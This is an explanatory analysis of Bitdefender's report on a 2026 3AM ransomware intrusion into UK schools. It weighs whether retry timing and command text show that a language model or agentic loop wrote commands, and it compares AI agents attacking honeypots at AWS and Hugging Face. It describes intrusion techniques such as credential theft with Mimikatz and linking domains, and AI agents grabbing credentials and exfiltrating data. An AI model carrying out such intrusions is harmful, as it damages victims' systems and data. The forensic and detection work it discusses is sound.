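# Bitdefender's evidence of AI use in the 3AM ransomware attack on UK schools

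## What happened at the schools and what Bitdefender reported

In September 2026 an attacker broke into the networks of a group of schools in the United Kingdom, copied financial files and encrypted 37 machines with ransomware, a program that scrambles files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The security company Bitdefender investigated, and on 3 November 2026 it published *3AM Hits European Schools*, by its researcher Marius Baciu. Baciu wrote that the attacker was an affiliate of a ransomware group called 3AM, and that parts of the intrusion looked like the work of a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots.

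Bitdefender had records of which commands ran on the schools' machines and when, and Baciu infers from these that AI was probably producing the commands. Baciu writes that the company can document nothing about the model itself because it never had access to the computer the attacker worked from.

Nobody outside Bitdefender appears to have published an analysis of the same records. The news stories of 3 and 4 November retell the company's account, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. Bitdefender also sells the kind of security software it advises schools to install. This commercial interest makes it reasonable to want other investigators to examine the logs, though it casts little doubt on the company's chronology.

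### 3AM and its affiliates

3AM, also written ThreeAM, is a ransomware-as-a-service group. Such a group writes and maintains the encrypting program and lets affiliates use it, typically in return for a share of any ransom. An affiliate is a person or team that gets into a victim's network, moves through it and then runs the program there.

Criminals can divide the work further. Kreza (2025), an analyst at the security company Darktrace, describes ransomware operations that increasingly rely on compartmentalised affiliate models, in which "initial access brokers" have a separate role. These brokers break into networks and sell access to others.

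Because of this arrangement, one affiliate's work in one network is poor evidence about 3AM's other affiliates and no evidence about the people who wrote the encryptor. Saying that "3AM uses AI" would go well beyond what Bitdefender observed. It is also possible that one person first got into the schools' network and a different person was active there later.

Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* that 3AM's encryptor, which is written in the programming language Rust, was first seen in February 2023. The security company Sophos has described 3AM attackers who phoned an organisation's staff and disguised the number so that the call seemed to come from the organisation's IT department. In one attack it describes, the intruder stayed inside the network for nine days before trying to deploy ransomware.

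At the schools, too, nine days passed between the first recorded activity and the encryption of the machines. If a model took part, it did not obviously make the attack as a whole faster than an ordinary one. The comparison is limited because it rests on one earlier case, and the attacker may have been in the schools' network for longer than the records show. Bitdefender's argument about speed concerns the seconds between one command and the next.

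### The tools

Apart from the encryptor, the attacker mostly used programs that come with Windows rather than custom malware, a technique security researchers call living off the land. It is harder to detect because administrators run the same programs every day for legitimate reasons. There are few known malicious files to find, so security software has to detect abnormal use of normal programs instead.

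Baciu lists the main ones:

- PowerShell, the Windows command line and scripting language.
- WMI, or Windows Management Instrumentation, which lets an administrator run commands on other machines across the network.
- reg, which edits the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.
- netsh, which changes network settings.
- rundll32, which runs code stored in library files.
- The standard Windows utilities for managing domains and for scheduling tasks.

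The attacker also brought in a few publicly available tools. Mimikatz extracts passwords and other login secrets from a Windows machine. Another tool resembled Impacket, an open-source toolkit that can run commands on Windows machines remotely. The third was a published script for Veeam, a widely used backup product. Baciu's account therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the whole operation, except for the encryptor, as built on legitimate tools that were already there, a description that several news stories repeated. Mimikatz does not ship with Windows, and few schools would have it installed.

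Baciu is right that none of this is novel. In an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the high-severity attacks involved living off the land. Four of the five programs that attackers abused most often in that study (netsh, PowerShell, reg and rundll32) were also used at the schools. The choice of tools therefore does not help distinguish a model from a person, because human attackers have used the same ones for years and a model trained on public writing about such attacks would probably suggest them too.

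These tools matter to the question of AI use because each takes a text command and returns text, either a result or an error message. Language models read and write text, so an attacker who lives off the land can have a model write many of the commands without building special software.

### What an agentic loop is

Baciu argues that several things in the records point to an "agentic loop", a program that gives each command's result to a language model and runs the command the model writes next. In an intrusion, a person would set a goal, such as getting a certain command to run on a certain machine. The model would write a command, and the program would send it to the target and return the output to the model. If the output was an error message, the model would write a corrected command. The cycle would repeat until the command worked or somebody stopped it.

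A person can also do the program's part by hand, pasting an error message into a chatbot, then copying the suggested fix and running it. The chatbot contributes much the same thing either way, but only the automated version is strictly a loop, and only it can continue while the attacker is asleep or busy.

Baciu suspects a loop because of the short, even intervals between retries, details in the text of the commands (including a call to the backup software that does not match the manufacturer's documentation), and the way the attacker joined the schools' networks together. Baciu uses "retry" to mean a new attempt at a task after the previous command failed. The attacker might resend the command unchanged, edit it or rewrite it from scratch.

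### What Bitdefender could and could not see

Investigators of an intrusion like this one can draw on two kinds of evidence. The attacked machines keep victim-side traces of which commands ran, when, under which account, and what files they created. The attacker's machine or the AI model's provider may hold operator-side records, such as the attacker's prompts and the model's replies.

Operator-side records can settle whether a model took part because they contain its output and the instructions that led to it. Victim-side traces are only indirect evidence, since a command looks the same in a Windows log whether a person typed it, a script generated it or a model wrote it. But the log can preserve a pattern over many commands, and the investigator then has to judge how likely a person, a script or a model would be to produce that pattern.

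Bitdefender had only traces from the victims' side. Baciu acknowledges that the company therefore could not establish which model the attacker used, whether it ran on the attacker's own hardware or on a remote service, or whether a person was copying instructions and results between the model and the schools' machines.

The last of these is a significant concession, because if a person was doing the copying, there was no agentic loop in the strict sense, only an attacker using a chatbot in another window. Baciu's caveat therefore leaves two versions of the AI claim. The weaker is that a model wrote some of the commands, and the stronger is that software passed results to a model and ran its answers without a person in between. Evidence for the weaker version doesn't necessarily support the stronger. Both versions involve a model, but a sceptical reader could doubt even that, since a skilled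 person might have used prepared scripts instead.

### Three categories, and a case between them

Baciu sorts attacks that involve AI into three broad categories.

In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in large quantities. Bitdefender's example is its March 2026 research on APT36, an espionage group that outside researchers generally link to Pakistan. Bitdefender called the group's malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software with little human checking.

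In an AI-assisted attack, people still write the malware, and a model helps them write it faster. An example is SilkParasite, an espionage campaign in Central Asia that Bitdefender tied to China in August 2026.

In an AI-operated attack, AI chooses and writes the commands, reads the results and adjusts, as an attacker at a keyboard would. Baciu points out that this category describes who or what is carrying out the attack, while the other two describe how somebody made the malware.

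The school case fits none of these neatly. Hardly any of the software was custom-made, so the two categories about making malware barely apply. Baciu thinks something other than a person was at work in the network, but only some of the time. At other times, the commands came at the pace of somebody reading the output and deciding what to do. The term "hybrid operation" refers to this mix, in which a person seems to be acting in some parts and a model in others. Bitdefender thinks the person chose the objectives, while the model did the repetitive work of getting each step to function.

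Baciu's three categories don't cover an attacker who consults a chatbot during a break-in and pastes in its suggestions, which may be what happened here. The attacker is not using AI to build malware, and AI is not running the intrusion, since the person approves every step. This is probably the simplest way for a criminal to use a language model, and it is one of the arrangements Bitdefender says it cannot rule out. The word "hybrid" is broad enough to cover it, but a reader who sees the word in a headline will more likely picture an autonomous agent working alongside a person.

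Coker also quotes Bitdefender's researchers as saying that the hybrid approach works, makes economic sense for attackers and will become more common in 2027. That forecast may well be correct, but one intrusion is little evidence of a trend, and the attack's success is weak evidence that the AI part was what worked. The same researchers said that nothing in the attack "needed skill or spend that these attackers did not already have". If so, the affiliate could have done all of it without a model. A competent ransomware crew would be expected to do the same damage at the schools with or without AI, so the argument that AI was used has to rest on finer details than the outcome.

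### The intrusion from 10 to 19 September

Bitdefender could not determine how the attacker first got in. The earliest activity it found dates from 10 September, but the intrusion may have begun earlier. The attacker may have phoned someone while posing as the IT department, a tactic Sophos describes, or bought access from a broker, but no public evidence points to either.

**10 September.** The attacker targeted the backup system first. According to Coker, they took the login credentials stored there and decrypted them with the Windows Data Protection API, a service that encrypts secrets for other programs. The service protects secrets if someone steals the disk, but it is much less useful against an intruder who already controls the machine, because Windows will decrypt the secrets for that intruder just as it does for the backup software.

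Backup servers are a common early target in ransomware attacks. They have to log in to the machines they back up, so the accounts they store often have broad privileges. They also hold the copies that would let a victim recover without paying. Bitdefender's advice to other organisations includes expecting attackers to target backup infrastructure.

On **12 and 13 September**, the attacker began testing connections from one machine to others. Windows can record which program, called the parent process, started another. Here the parent was SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. A database server has little ordinary reason to launch network tests, so this usually suggests that somebody is issuing commands through the database. Monitoring software can flag this pattern.

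The attacker then used stolen administrator credentials to send a series of commands to the WMI service on a target machine. Each command depended on the output of the previous one, but Coker does not specify whether a person or a model read that output. The quick retries that Bitdefender bases its argument about timing on occurred at this stage, on 13 September.

On 14 September, the attacker tried to secure their access by running Mimikatz to collect more credentials and creating two backdoor accounts with domain-administrator rights, each by a different method. A domain is an independent directory of accounts and computers, run with Microsoft's Active Directory software, and a domain administrator controls essentially every machine in it. If the schools' IT staff had found and deleted one account, the attacker would still have had the other.

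At some point the attacker gathered about 40 financial files using robocopy, a copying tool that comes with Windows, and sent them to a server they controlled as ordinary web uploads. Ransomware crews often steal data before they encrypt anything so that they can threaten to publish it even if the victim has good backups.

The accounts differ slightly on when the theft happened. Coker describes it after the events of 14 September and before those of the 19th, but gives no date. Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, lists it after the attacker moved into other domains. The order affects whether the files could have come from several schools or only from the part of the network that the attacker entered first, but neither account gives enough detail to decide.

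Coker also quotes Bitdefender's researchers on a "registry-as-transport channel", which they consider unusual and a strong sign for defenders to search for. Coker does not explain the mechanism, but the phrase suggests that the attacker carried data in Windows registry entries instead of the usual file or network connection. Such an odd choice helps defenders recognise the same attacker elsewhere, but on its own it is not a sign of AI, since people invent odd workarounds too.

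Most of the damage came on 19 September, the last day. Within about three hours, the attacker linked three separate Active Directory domains with two-way trusts, which let accounts from each domain log on in the others, and extended the backdoor account's access across the schools' systems. The intrusion spread between schools this way, and Bitdefender regards the episode as the clearest example of a person and a model sharing the work.

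From there, according to Coker, the attacker reached 50 machines, operating from an "unmanaged host", which generally means a computer on the network without the organisation's monitoring software. Such a machine is useful to an attacker because it records little that investigators can later collect, so they have to reconstruct its activity mainly from the machines it connected to. Bitdefender recommends installing an endpoint agent (a monitoring program) on every machine, which addresses this weakness. To address the spread between schools, it also recommends keeping the administrative accounts of separate domains apart and never storing privileged credentials for several domains in one place.

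The attacker then tried to remove the endpoint detection and response software, which watches for suspicious activity on each computer. Coker and Ladner mention only attempts, so it is unclear whether the attacker succeeded. Finally, the attacker ran the 3AM encryptor on 37 machines. (Coker writes "decrypting" at one point, evidently by mistake, since the same article opens with 37 machines encrypted.) Ladner adds that the attacker deleted system-state backups, which are copies of the core Windows configuration. On the servers that run a domain, those copies include the directory of accounts, so losing them can make recovery much slower.

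Coker mentions no ransom demand or payment and does not say whether the stolen files appeared online. Coker also does not describe how the attack affected the schools day to day, such as whether lessons were cancelled or payroll was delayed. The known damage is therefore limited to counts of about 40 files, three domains and 37 machines.

### One intrusion, described in several ways

The press coverage gives an inflated impression of the number of attacks. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, has "attacks on schools" in the headline and "a campaign" directly below it. *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the right figure, but a hurried reader could take it to mean 37 schools. By contrast, both Ladner and Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted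 Ransomware Attack*, refer to a single school.

Bitdefender's own wording contributes to the confusion over whether there was one attack or several. The title of Baciu's account refers to "European Schools" in the plural, while the text refers to a breached "school estate" and to "a school in the UK". These descriptions are consistent if one affiliate carried out a single intrusion that spread from one part of a connected estate to other schools. The case therefore counts once as evidence about AI use, rather than as a series of attacks in which the same signs recurred.

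It is unclear from the available figures how many schools were involved. Three domains may not correspond to three schools, since one domain can serve several sites and a single school can run several domains.

The accounts also differ slightly on how many machines the attack involved. Coker reports that the attacker reached 50 and encrypted 37 of them, while Ladner writes that about 47 systems were affected and about 37 encrypted. The two totals may measure different things, since an attacker can reach a machine without changing anything on it, and Ladner's figures are approximate. No one has published an explanation of the gap, but it makes little practical difference, because the attacker encrypted 74% to 79% of the machines, depending on the total. Every account that gives a number puts the machines encrypted at 37, so that is the safest measure of the damage.

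The sources differ in how broadly they describe the attack as a "first". Baciu calls it "the first case of this kind we have investigated", while Coker quotes Bitdefender as saying it is the first such case the company has "documented in Europe". The first statement implies the second, and both cover only Bitdefender's own cases. Ladner reports more broadly that Bitdefender considers this the first operation of its kind in Europe, a claim that would also cover attacks that other firms investigated and attacks that nobody recognised as involving AI. "Of this kind" means a hybrid of person and model, so none of these statements makes this the first attack in which AI ran an intrusion.

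### Statements from anyone else

News searches found no statement on the case from the schools, the police, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (the government body that advises on such attacks) or 3AM, and no coverage after 4 November. Bitdefender did not name the victim in any of the passages that journalists quoted, which makes it difficult for others to confirm or add to the story. Ransomware groups often run websites where they name victims who refuse to pay. An entry on 3AM's site could confirm who the victim was and roughly when the attack took place, but it would reveal little about how the affiliate had worked.

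In the same week, on 5 November, Woollacott (2026) reported a data theft affecting at least 39 schools in Bristol, in *320,000 school files published on dark web after attack on education platform*. On 29 September, ten days after the encryption in the 3AM case, attackers hacked Trading with Schools, a platform that the schools used for payroll, scheduling and staff records. The story is easy to mistake for a follow-up to the 3AM case, but no link between the two attacks has emerged. The council statements and police investigation that Woollacott describes concern the Bristol theft and do not officially confirm anything in Bitdefender's account.

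## The timing of the retries

Bitdefender's most detailed example of quick retries lasted little more than two minutes. On 13 September the attacker ran a PowerShell command, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker tried a version with one function call changed. After another 47 seconds the attacker switched from PowerShell to wmic, an older command-line tool for WMI, and rewrote the command for it.

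The rewrite arrived two seconds faster than the small edit before it. Baciu would expect a person to take noticeably longer to write it by hand.

Baciu reports that each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, and that big changes took no longer than small ones. Starting a different task took minutes. Earlier on 13 September, before the retries, the attacker had sent simpler commands two to sixteen minutes apart, a pace that Baciu attributes to a person.

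Baciu's wording does not make clear whether the nine retries include the three just described. Coker writes of the "next nine retries", which would make twelve in all, but nine is the safer figure.

### The argument from the size of the change

People take longer to write long commands than short ones. If a person had written these retries by hand, the delay should have grown with the amount of new text. It didn't, so Baciu infers that a model was probably writing the retries.

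A language model fits this pattern because it can write a line or two of text within seconds. A longer command takes it longer, but the extra second or so would be hard to notice in a 40-second delay. However, many current models reason before they answer and spend longer on harder problems, so a model's delays would not necessarily be equal.

The argument rests on the rewrite taking no longer than the two simpler retries. A person could have made those unaided, since anyone can repeat a command within 41 seconds and an experienced administrator can change one call in 49.

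Baciu also treats the contrast between quick retries and slow moves to new tasks as a sign of a hybrid operation. This is weaker evidence, because a person working alone would probably show the same contrast. Somebody fixing a failed command already knows the goal, the machine and the error, while somebody starting a new task has to read results and make a plan. The long gaps may also include time that the attacker spent on another machine or away from the keyboard. And the two ranges nearly meet, with the slowest retry at 101 seconds and the shortest of the earlier gaps at two minutes.

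### What one interval contains

The time between two commands in a log covers several steps:

*interval = running the earlier command + returning its output + reading the output + deciding what to try + writing the next command + sending it*

Writing should clearly take longer for larger changes. Deciding might too, since switching to another tool usually takes more thought than trying the same thing again.

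The unchanged re-run required no writing, and a person can usually repeat the last command with a couple of keystrokes. Nearly all of the 41 seconds that passed must therefore have gone on the other steps. If those steps took equally long in the next two intervals, writing took about eight seconds for the one-call edit and about six for the complete rewrite.

A person typing at a moderate 40 words a minute enters about 20 characters in six seconds. A wmic command that names a remote machine and a program to run there is normally longer than that, and one of 150 characters would take about 45 seconds. A person who began typing the wmic version only after reading that the third attempt had failed would almost certainly have needed more than six extra seconds.

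However, the six-second figure assumes that everything except the writing stayed the same. This may be wrong, because each interval includes the running time of the previous command, and that command varied.

| New attempt | Delay | New text needed | Command that ran during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same PowerShell command | 41 s | None | The original |
| One call changed | 49 s | A small edit | The original, for the second time |
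| Rewrite for wmic | 47 s | A whole command | The edited version |

Comparing the 41- and 49-second intervals is reasonably fair because the same command ran in both, but comparing 41 seconds with 47 is less fair. If the original command hung for 20 seconds before it failed and the edited one failed at once, the attacker would have had 26 seconds, not six, to write the wmic version. That is enough for nearly 90 characters at the same typing speed.

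The steps can also overlap. A command sent to another machine may hang for some time before it returns an error, and the attacker can prepare the next attempt while waiting. Someone who had just run the same command a second time would have good reason to start on an alternative. The wmic attempt came 96 seconds after that re-run, which is plenty of time for a competent person to make a small edit and draft one new command.

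The unchanged re-run supports Baciu's argument by making the rewrite seem quick. But it also complicates the argument, because it suggests that most of each delay had nothing to do with writing. If most of the delay was waiting, a person could have done the writing in that time.

If about 40 seconds of each interval was fixed, the slowest retry left roughly a minute for writing. A person can type about 200 characters in that time, so they could have typed that command by hand. Baciu said the size of the change made no difference, which implies that the slowest retries weren't simply the biggest rewrites. An outside investigator would want to check this detail against the logs most of all.

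None of the nine retries came in under 40 seconds. The commands or the connection may have been slow. Baciu also mentions an implant, a program the attacker had placed on a victim's machine to receive instructions. Many implants check for new instructions periodically instead of keeping a connection open. If this one did, a newly written command would have waited for the next check, and the delays would have looked similar whether a person or an AI wrote the commands. Investigators with network records could test this, because regular checks leave traffic even when no command is waiting.

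### Other ways to produce the same delays

A person pasting text to and from a chatbot would produce delays much like those at the schools. One such exchange could plausibly take 40 to 90 seconds, and copying a long command takes no longer than copying a short one. The lack of any retry under 40 seconds arguably fits this explanation better than an automated loop, which can respond as soon as the output arrives.

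In *The Agent Behavior* (2025), an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, took 68.2 seconds on a defensive coding task. People who worked manually, through a dialogue with a language model, took 615 seconds, nine times as long. But they were building a whole parser (a program that turns raw text into structured data) over several rounds of dialogue, so the result doesn't rule out a single 45-second exchange to fix one command.

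A person with prepared alternatives could also have switched tools in six seconds. Attackers who do the same job in many networks have reason to keep notes of commands that work. PowerShell and wmic can both send instructions to WMI, so one is an obvious fallback for the other. An attacker with both versions in a text file would only need to change the machine's name and paste the command.

Prepared commands explain the sequence of 13 September quite well. The explanation is less convincing if many of the nine retries corrected a particular error, because nobody can prepare such corrections in advance. But that objection is about what the attacker changed, and the delays fit prepared commands as well as they fit the use of a model.

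An ordinary script with no language model could also have produced the retries. Programmers commonly write scripts that repeat a failed command once, in case the fault was temporary, and then try a variant or another tool, and the sequence at the schools follows that pattern. A fixed pause between attempts would also explain why the three delays are within eight seconds of each other.

The wider range of 40 to 101 seconds looks less like a fixed pause, but a script's timing can also vary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* examines sessions on a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do to it. Sessions with the same count of 22 commands and the same password-change prompt, a pattern typical of automated scripts, lasted from 1.63 to 233.05 seconds. Network conditions and slow machines can evidently make the same routine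 take much longer.

A single script is unlikely to have run everything on 13 September, because there were gaps of up to sixteen minutes between simple commands. A person who used a script only for the step that kept failing could have produced both the gaps and the timing of the retries. Here too, the text of the retries would be more informative than their timing, because a conventional script can only try what its programmer anticipated.

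The delays are strong evidence against only one explanation, that a person read each error and then typed the next command from scratch. They give some support to the claim that a model wrote commands, but very little to the claim that an automated loop was running.

### How quickly AI agents work elsewhere

Researchers have used timing to look for AI attackers since at least 2024. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), researchers tested their own agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, before putting a honeypot on the public internet. The agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. By that standard the attacker at the schools looks human, since even the fastest retry took more than 20 times as long as the agents' typical reply. But the standard is old and came from short exchanges with a model that did not reason at length first.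 The commands at the schools may also have taken a long time to run.

A newer case also suggests that an agent can move much faster. On 3 December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, described an intruder on MadPot, its network of honeypots. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AWS had disguised a decoy as a Model Context Protocol server, which connects AI models to outside tools. The decoy's fake tools appeared to give access to cloud credentials.

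*AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that the AI agent in an AWS honeypot picked out the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. It went on to carry out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, an average of one every 8.1 seconds. It tried five ways of moving data and switched immediately when one failed. The retries at the schools were roughly five to twelve times slower than the agent's average pace.

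The AWS case is an imperfect comparison, though. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) describes the agent as working almost without human help, but AWS, like Bitdefender, observed the attack from the target's side. *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026) calls the intruder only a "probable" AI in its headline. If AWS recognised the agent partly by its speed, the case can't independently establish how fast agents are. A decoy may also respond more quickly than a busy school server.

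AI sometimes corrects errors more slowly. According to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), the AI in the JadePuffer attack recovered from a failed login and completed its task within 31 seconds, close to the 40-second minimum at the schools.

The clearest design among these comparisons comes from a study of web browsing. *Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026) compares people, conventional bots and AI agents on a test shopping site, with tasks such as finding a USB drive. The bots followed fixed rules, while the agents used language models to interpret pages and choose actions. The data covered 72 human visits, 432 bot visits and 216 agent visits.

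The agents were not faster than the people. The median gap between requests to the site was 3.22 seconds for agents, 0.59 for people and 0.40 for bots. The median visit, measured from first request to last, took 43.6 seconds for agents, 39.4 for people and 4.4 for bots. Short gaps in a person's traffic may not reflect quick thinking, because one click can make a browser request many files. Still, these figures are a reason not to treat speed as the mark of a language model, since the visitors who finished much sooner than people on this site were the conventional bots.

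The researchers also trained four statistical models to sort visits into the three groups, using 40 features the site could observe. All four correctly identified the 24 human visits in the test set, and their only mistakes were in telling bots and agents apart. One labelled 47 of 360 bot visits as agents. This suggests that software with many kinds of data can often distinguish people from machines, but that distinguishing a language model from an ordinary script is harder. The shopping site could also record pointer movements and scrolling, which are absent from a series of Windows commands.

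Related research treats timing as one clue among several. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of requests with data from the encrypted connection, the web requests themselves and behaviour inside the browser. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model controlling an agent from the order of its actions and the time between them. It assumes that the visitor is automated, which is the point in dispute at the schools. It also attributes the resulting pattern to the model and its harness together. The harness is the program that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. The same model could therefore show different delays in two attackers' setups.

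*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender in nearly Bitdefender's position, who can see only the traces left on the victim's side. The researchers built decoy services that make an agent do something that helps identify it before it gets the credentials it is seeking. Using these decoys, they identified the correct model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time and, in a separate experiment, the correct harness among four in 92% of runs.

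In one of their tests, the decoy deliberately holds a request open, and the defender learns the harness's time limit from when the agent gives up. The defender can interpret this delay because they know how long the decoy would have waited. Investigators working from an ordinary school network's logs don't control the response times, so they have to guess how much of each delay came from the machine, the connection or the attacker.

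*Signals in the Noise*, a June 2026 paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, proposes that AI under human direction has a "hybrid tempo", in which a person gives a command and waits for the result before giving the next. This is closer to the pattern at the schools and resembles Baciu's split between tasks and retries, but the paper presents a conceptual framework, not measurements of real attackers. The framework is also meant to distinguish AI acting alone from AI that a person directs, and a person using no AI gives commands and waits for results too.

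Attacks by AI agents often involve repeated failure. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent took 17,600 actions in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that most of them failed. Hugging Face said that such agents let an attacker replace a failed approach faster. The nine retries at the schools are similar, but there were far fewer of them, and people troubleshooting a network also fail repeatedly.

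### What nine intervals can establish

Nine delays are too few to show that delay and size of change were unrelated. A correlation is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when one rises exactly in step with the other. Even if the correlation among the nine retries were exactly 0, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.66 to 0.66. The data would therefore be compatible with no relation and also with a fairly strong tendency for bigger changes to take longer.

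That calculation treats the nine as independent, which overstates the evidence they provide. They come from one attacker in one network, and several may share a technical cause. A slow server or a particular implant could have affected them all. More retries from the same afternoon would add less evidence than a few from another intrusion by the same affiliate.

The way an investigator sorts the commands can also bias the comparison. The log does not show which commands are retries and which are new tasks, so the investigator has to decide. If a long pause leads them to count a command as a new task, the retries will appear quick partly because of the sorting. Investigators can avoid this by classifying the commands with the times hidden and then comparing the delays.

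A better test would apply the same measure to ransomware intrusions from before language models were widely available. If experienced attackers often switched from PowerShell to wmic within 50 seconds, the sequence of 13 September would be unremarkable. If they almost never did, the nine retries would be much stronger evidence of AI use.

### How the press described the speed

Some journalists were about as cautious as Bitdefender. Ahmed writes that the timing suggests "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting", which could mean a person using a chatbot, and Ofonagoro refers to signs of possible AI use.

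Others stated the inference more firmly. Coker writes that the speed of the rewrite "indicates" that an AI agent wrote the commands, although Baciu does not rule out a person using a chatbot. The summary line of Woollacott's article refers to "AI-automated attacks", which leaves out the human part of the hybrid.

Ladner makes the strongest claim, writing that the new attempts came much faster than a human attacker could have managed and that only agents could analyse errors and change configurations at such speed. The figures in the same article contradict this. One of these attempts repeated the same command after 41 seconds, and another repeated a command with one call changed after 49 seconds.

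## Signs of a model in the text of the commands

The delays between retries fit prepared commands about as well as they fit a language model, so much depends on what the commands contained. Baciu lists four features as "the usual tells of a model":

- A call to the web interface of Veeam, the backup product, used a port and a login method that do not match the manufacturer's documentation.
- The attacker left confirmation files, which exist only to show that a step worked.
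- Some output labelled itself, meaning that a command printed a heading or status word along with its result.
- The attacker's scripts included numbered revisions of the same script.

Coker reports that Bitdefender's researchers also said a model's involvement changes what the traces of an attack look like. That is plausible, but models learned to write commands from text written mostly by people, so most features of a model's commands also appear in commands that some people write. The strength of each feature as evidence depends on how much more often a model produces it than a human attacker does.

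### The Veeam error

Veeam's software has a REST API, which lets other programs send it requests over HTTP. An attacker has good reasons to try the API. According to *Veeam v13 REST API Automation* (eblack, 2026), a guide on Veeam's community site, it can list the servers that the backup system manages, the places where it stores backups and the records of its saved credentials.

The caller needs the right port, the number that directs a connection to one service on a machine, and the right way to log in. Veeam's *Resource URLs*, in the version 12 documentation, gives 9419 as the default port. According to Veeam's *Requesting Authorization*, the calling program usually sends a user name and password once, receives an access token (a temporary string of characters) and includes it in every later request. Baciu links to the version 12 edition of that page when describing the attacker's mistake.

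In summarizing the error, neither Baciu nor Ladner names the port or login method that the attacker used. This makes the error harder to weigh as evidence, because some mistakes would be much stronger signs of a model than others.

A language model can easily get such a call wrong. It writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns from its training text to calculate how probable each possible next piece is, given everything so far. It doesn't look anything up unless the attacker supplies the manual or a search tool.

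Suppose the model is writing a call to Veeam's REST API. Its training text probably includes several port numbers that follow the words "Veeam" and "REST API", and it may pick the wrong one. For the login, it is likely to send a user name and password directly, because many other products work that way. The finished call has correct syntax and looks like one that works, and nothing in it shows that the port is a guess.

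This mistake is more likely because Veeam has two interfaces with similar names. The older one belongs to Enterprise Manager, a separate component for managing backup servers. Veeam's *HTTP Authentication* lists the older interface's port as 9398 and its login method as Basic authentication, in which the caller sends an encoded user name and password in the header of the login request. Veeam's *Unleashing Modern Automation with new RESTful APIs in V11* introduced the newer interface as independent of Enterprise Manager.

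| Veeam interface | Default port | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Backup & Replication, from version 11 | 9419 | Access token |
| Enterprise Manager, current | 9398 | Basic authentication |
| Enterprise Manager, version 9.5 | 9399 | Basic authentication |

If the attacker used port 9398 with Basic authentication, the wrong port and the wrong login are one mistake, since anyone who confuses the two interfaces gets both wrong. But if the schools had Enterprise Manager installed, the call would have been correct for that component and would look wrong only when compared with the documentation for the other one.

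A combination that no Veeam interface has ever used, such as Enterprise Manager's port with the newer interface's token login, would be better evidence of a model. A model could produce it by blending two sets of instructions, but it could not come from copying a working script. A person relying on memory might also mix them up.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

A difference between product versions explains little. Veeam's *Requesting Authorization* for version 11 describes the same token login as later editions, and eblack's guide shows version 13 still using port 9419. Version 13 now also requires port 443 for its web service, according to a support reply in *Veeam B&R 13 Change Web Service Port 443* (2025). A call to that port could look odd beside the version 12 manual, but this would explain the port and not the login.

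A customised installation could also explain why the commands didn't use the default port. Veeam lets users choose a different port during installation, so an attacker who had discovered the schools' setting would have been right to ignore the default. Bitdefender could check the setting in the server's configuration.

An old script is a better explanation because it could account for both parts of the mismatch. Veeam's documentation for version 9.5 shows a login with Basic authentication on port 9399, which Veeam now describes as obsolete. Scripts that use this login remain in posts on Veeam's user forum, where an attacker could find them as easily as a model's developer could. An attacker working from notes several years old would make this error.

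If the faulty call came from the published Veeam script that the attacker brought in, the script's author made the mistake, and it isn't evidence of how the attacker worked. Baciu mentions the script and the call separately, which suggests that the call came from elsewhere. Comparing the two texts would quickly confirm whether it did.

Ordinary human confusion is another possible explanation, since Veeam's own customers have been confused about the two interfaces. In *Veeam.RestApiService is not listening on port 9419*, a forum thread, a customer who could not reach the newer interface checked a port setting in the Windows registry. A Veeam product manager replied that the setting seemed to belong to Enterprise Manager. The customer had the right port number, and the real problem was the licence. In *REST API*, a post on the same forum, Surujon asks which of the two interfaces a developer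 should use. The guide by eblack has a warning box about the two ports, probably because readers sometimes confuse them.

Baciu calls the error typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual. That is fair, but people also write from memory, and an intruder in someone else's network has more reason than most people to skip the manual. Ladner is less careful and attributes the mismatch to the model's knowledge in a heading, as if the cause were already known.

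A model would not necessarily make the mistake either. Many current systems can search the web, and a strong model may give the right port without searching. If a model did write the call, it may have been an older or smaller one, or one without access to the documentation.

Investigators could gather some of the missing evidence by asking a range of models for the same call many times, with and without access to the manual, and counting how often they produced the attacker's exact combination of port and login. If several models often produced it and no published script contained it, that would be good evidence that the attacker used a model. Frequent matches would be poor evidence if the combination appeared in a popular old script, because the models might have learned it from that script and the attacker might have copied it.

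The attacker's next attempt might also help distinguish a model from a person. Someone who opens the manual after a failure will probably correct the port and the login together. A model without the manual is more likely to make another plausible guess, especially since a wrong port often produces only a refused connection or no answer, which gives it little information. A series of plausible guesses, each wrong in a new way, would be more characteristic of a model than the single error that Baciu describes.

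### Confirmation files

The confirmation files' value as evidence depends partly on how the attacker sent commands. Many commands went to other machines through WMI, which can start a program remotely and report that it started, but does not return the program's output. Saving the output to a file is an obvious way for an attacker to see it. Impacket's WMI tool, which human attackers have used for years, saves the output in a temporary file on the target and then reads it back.

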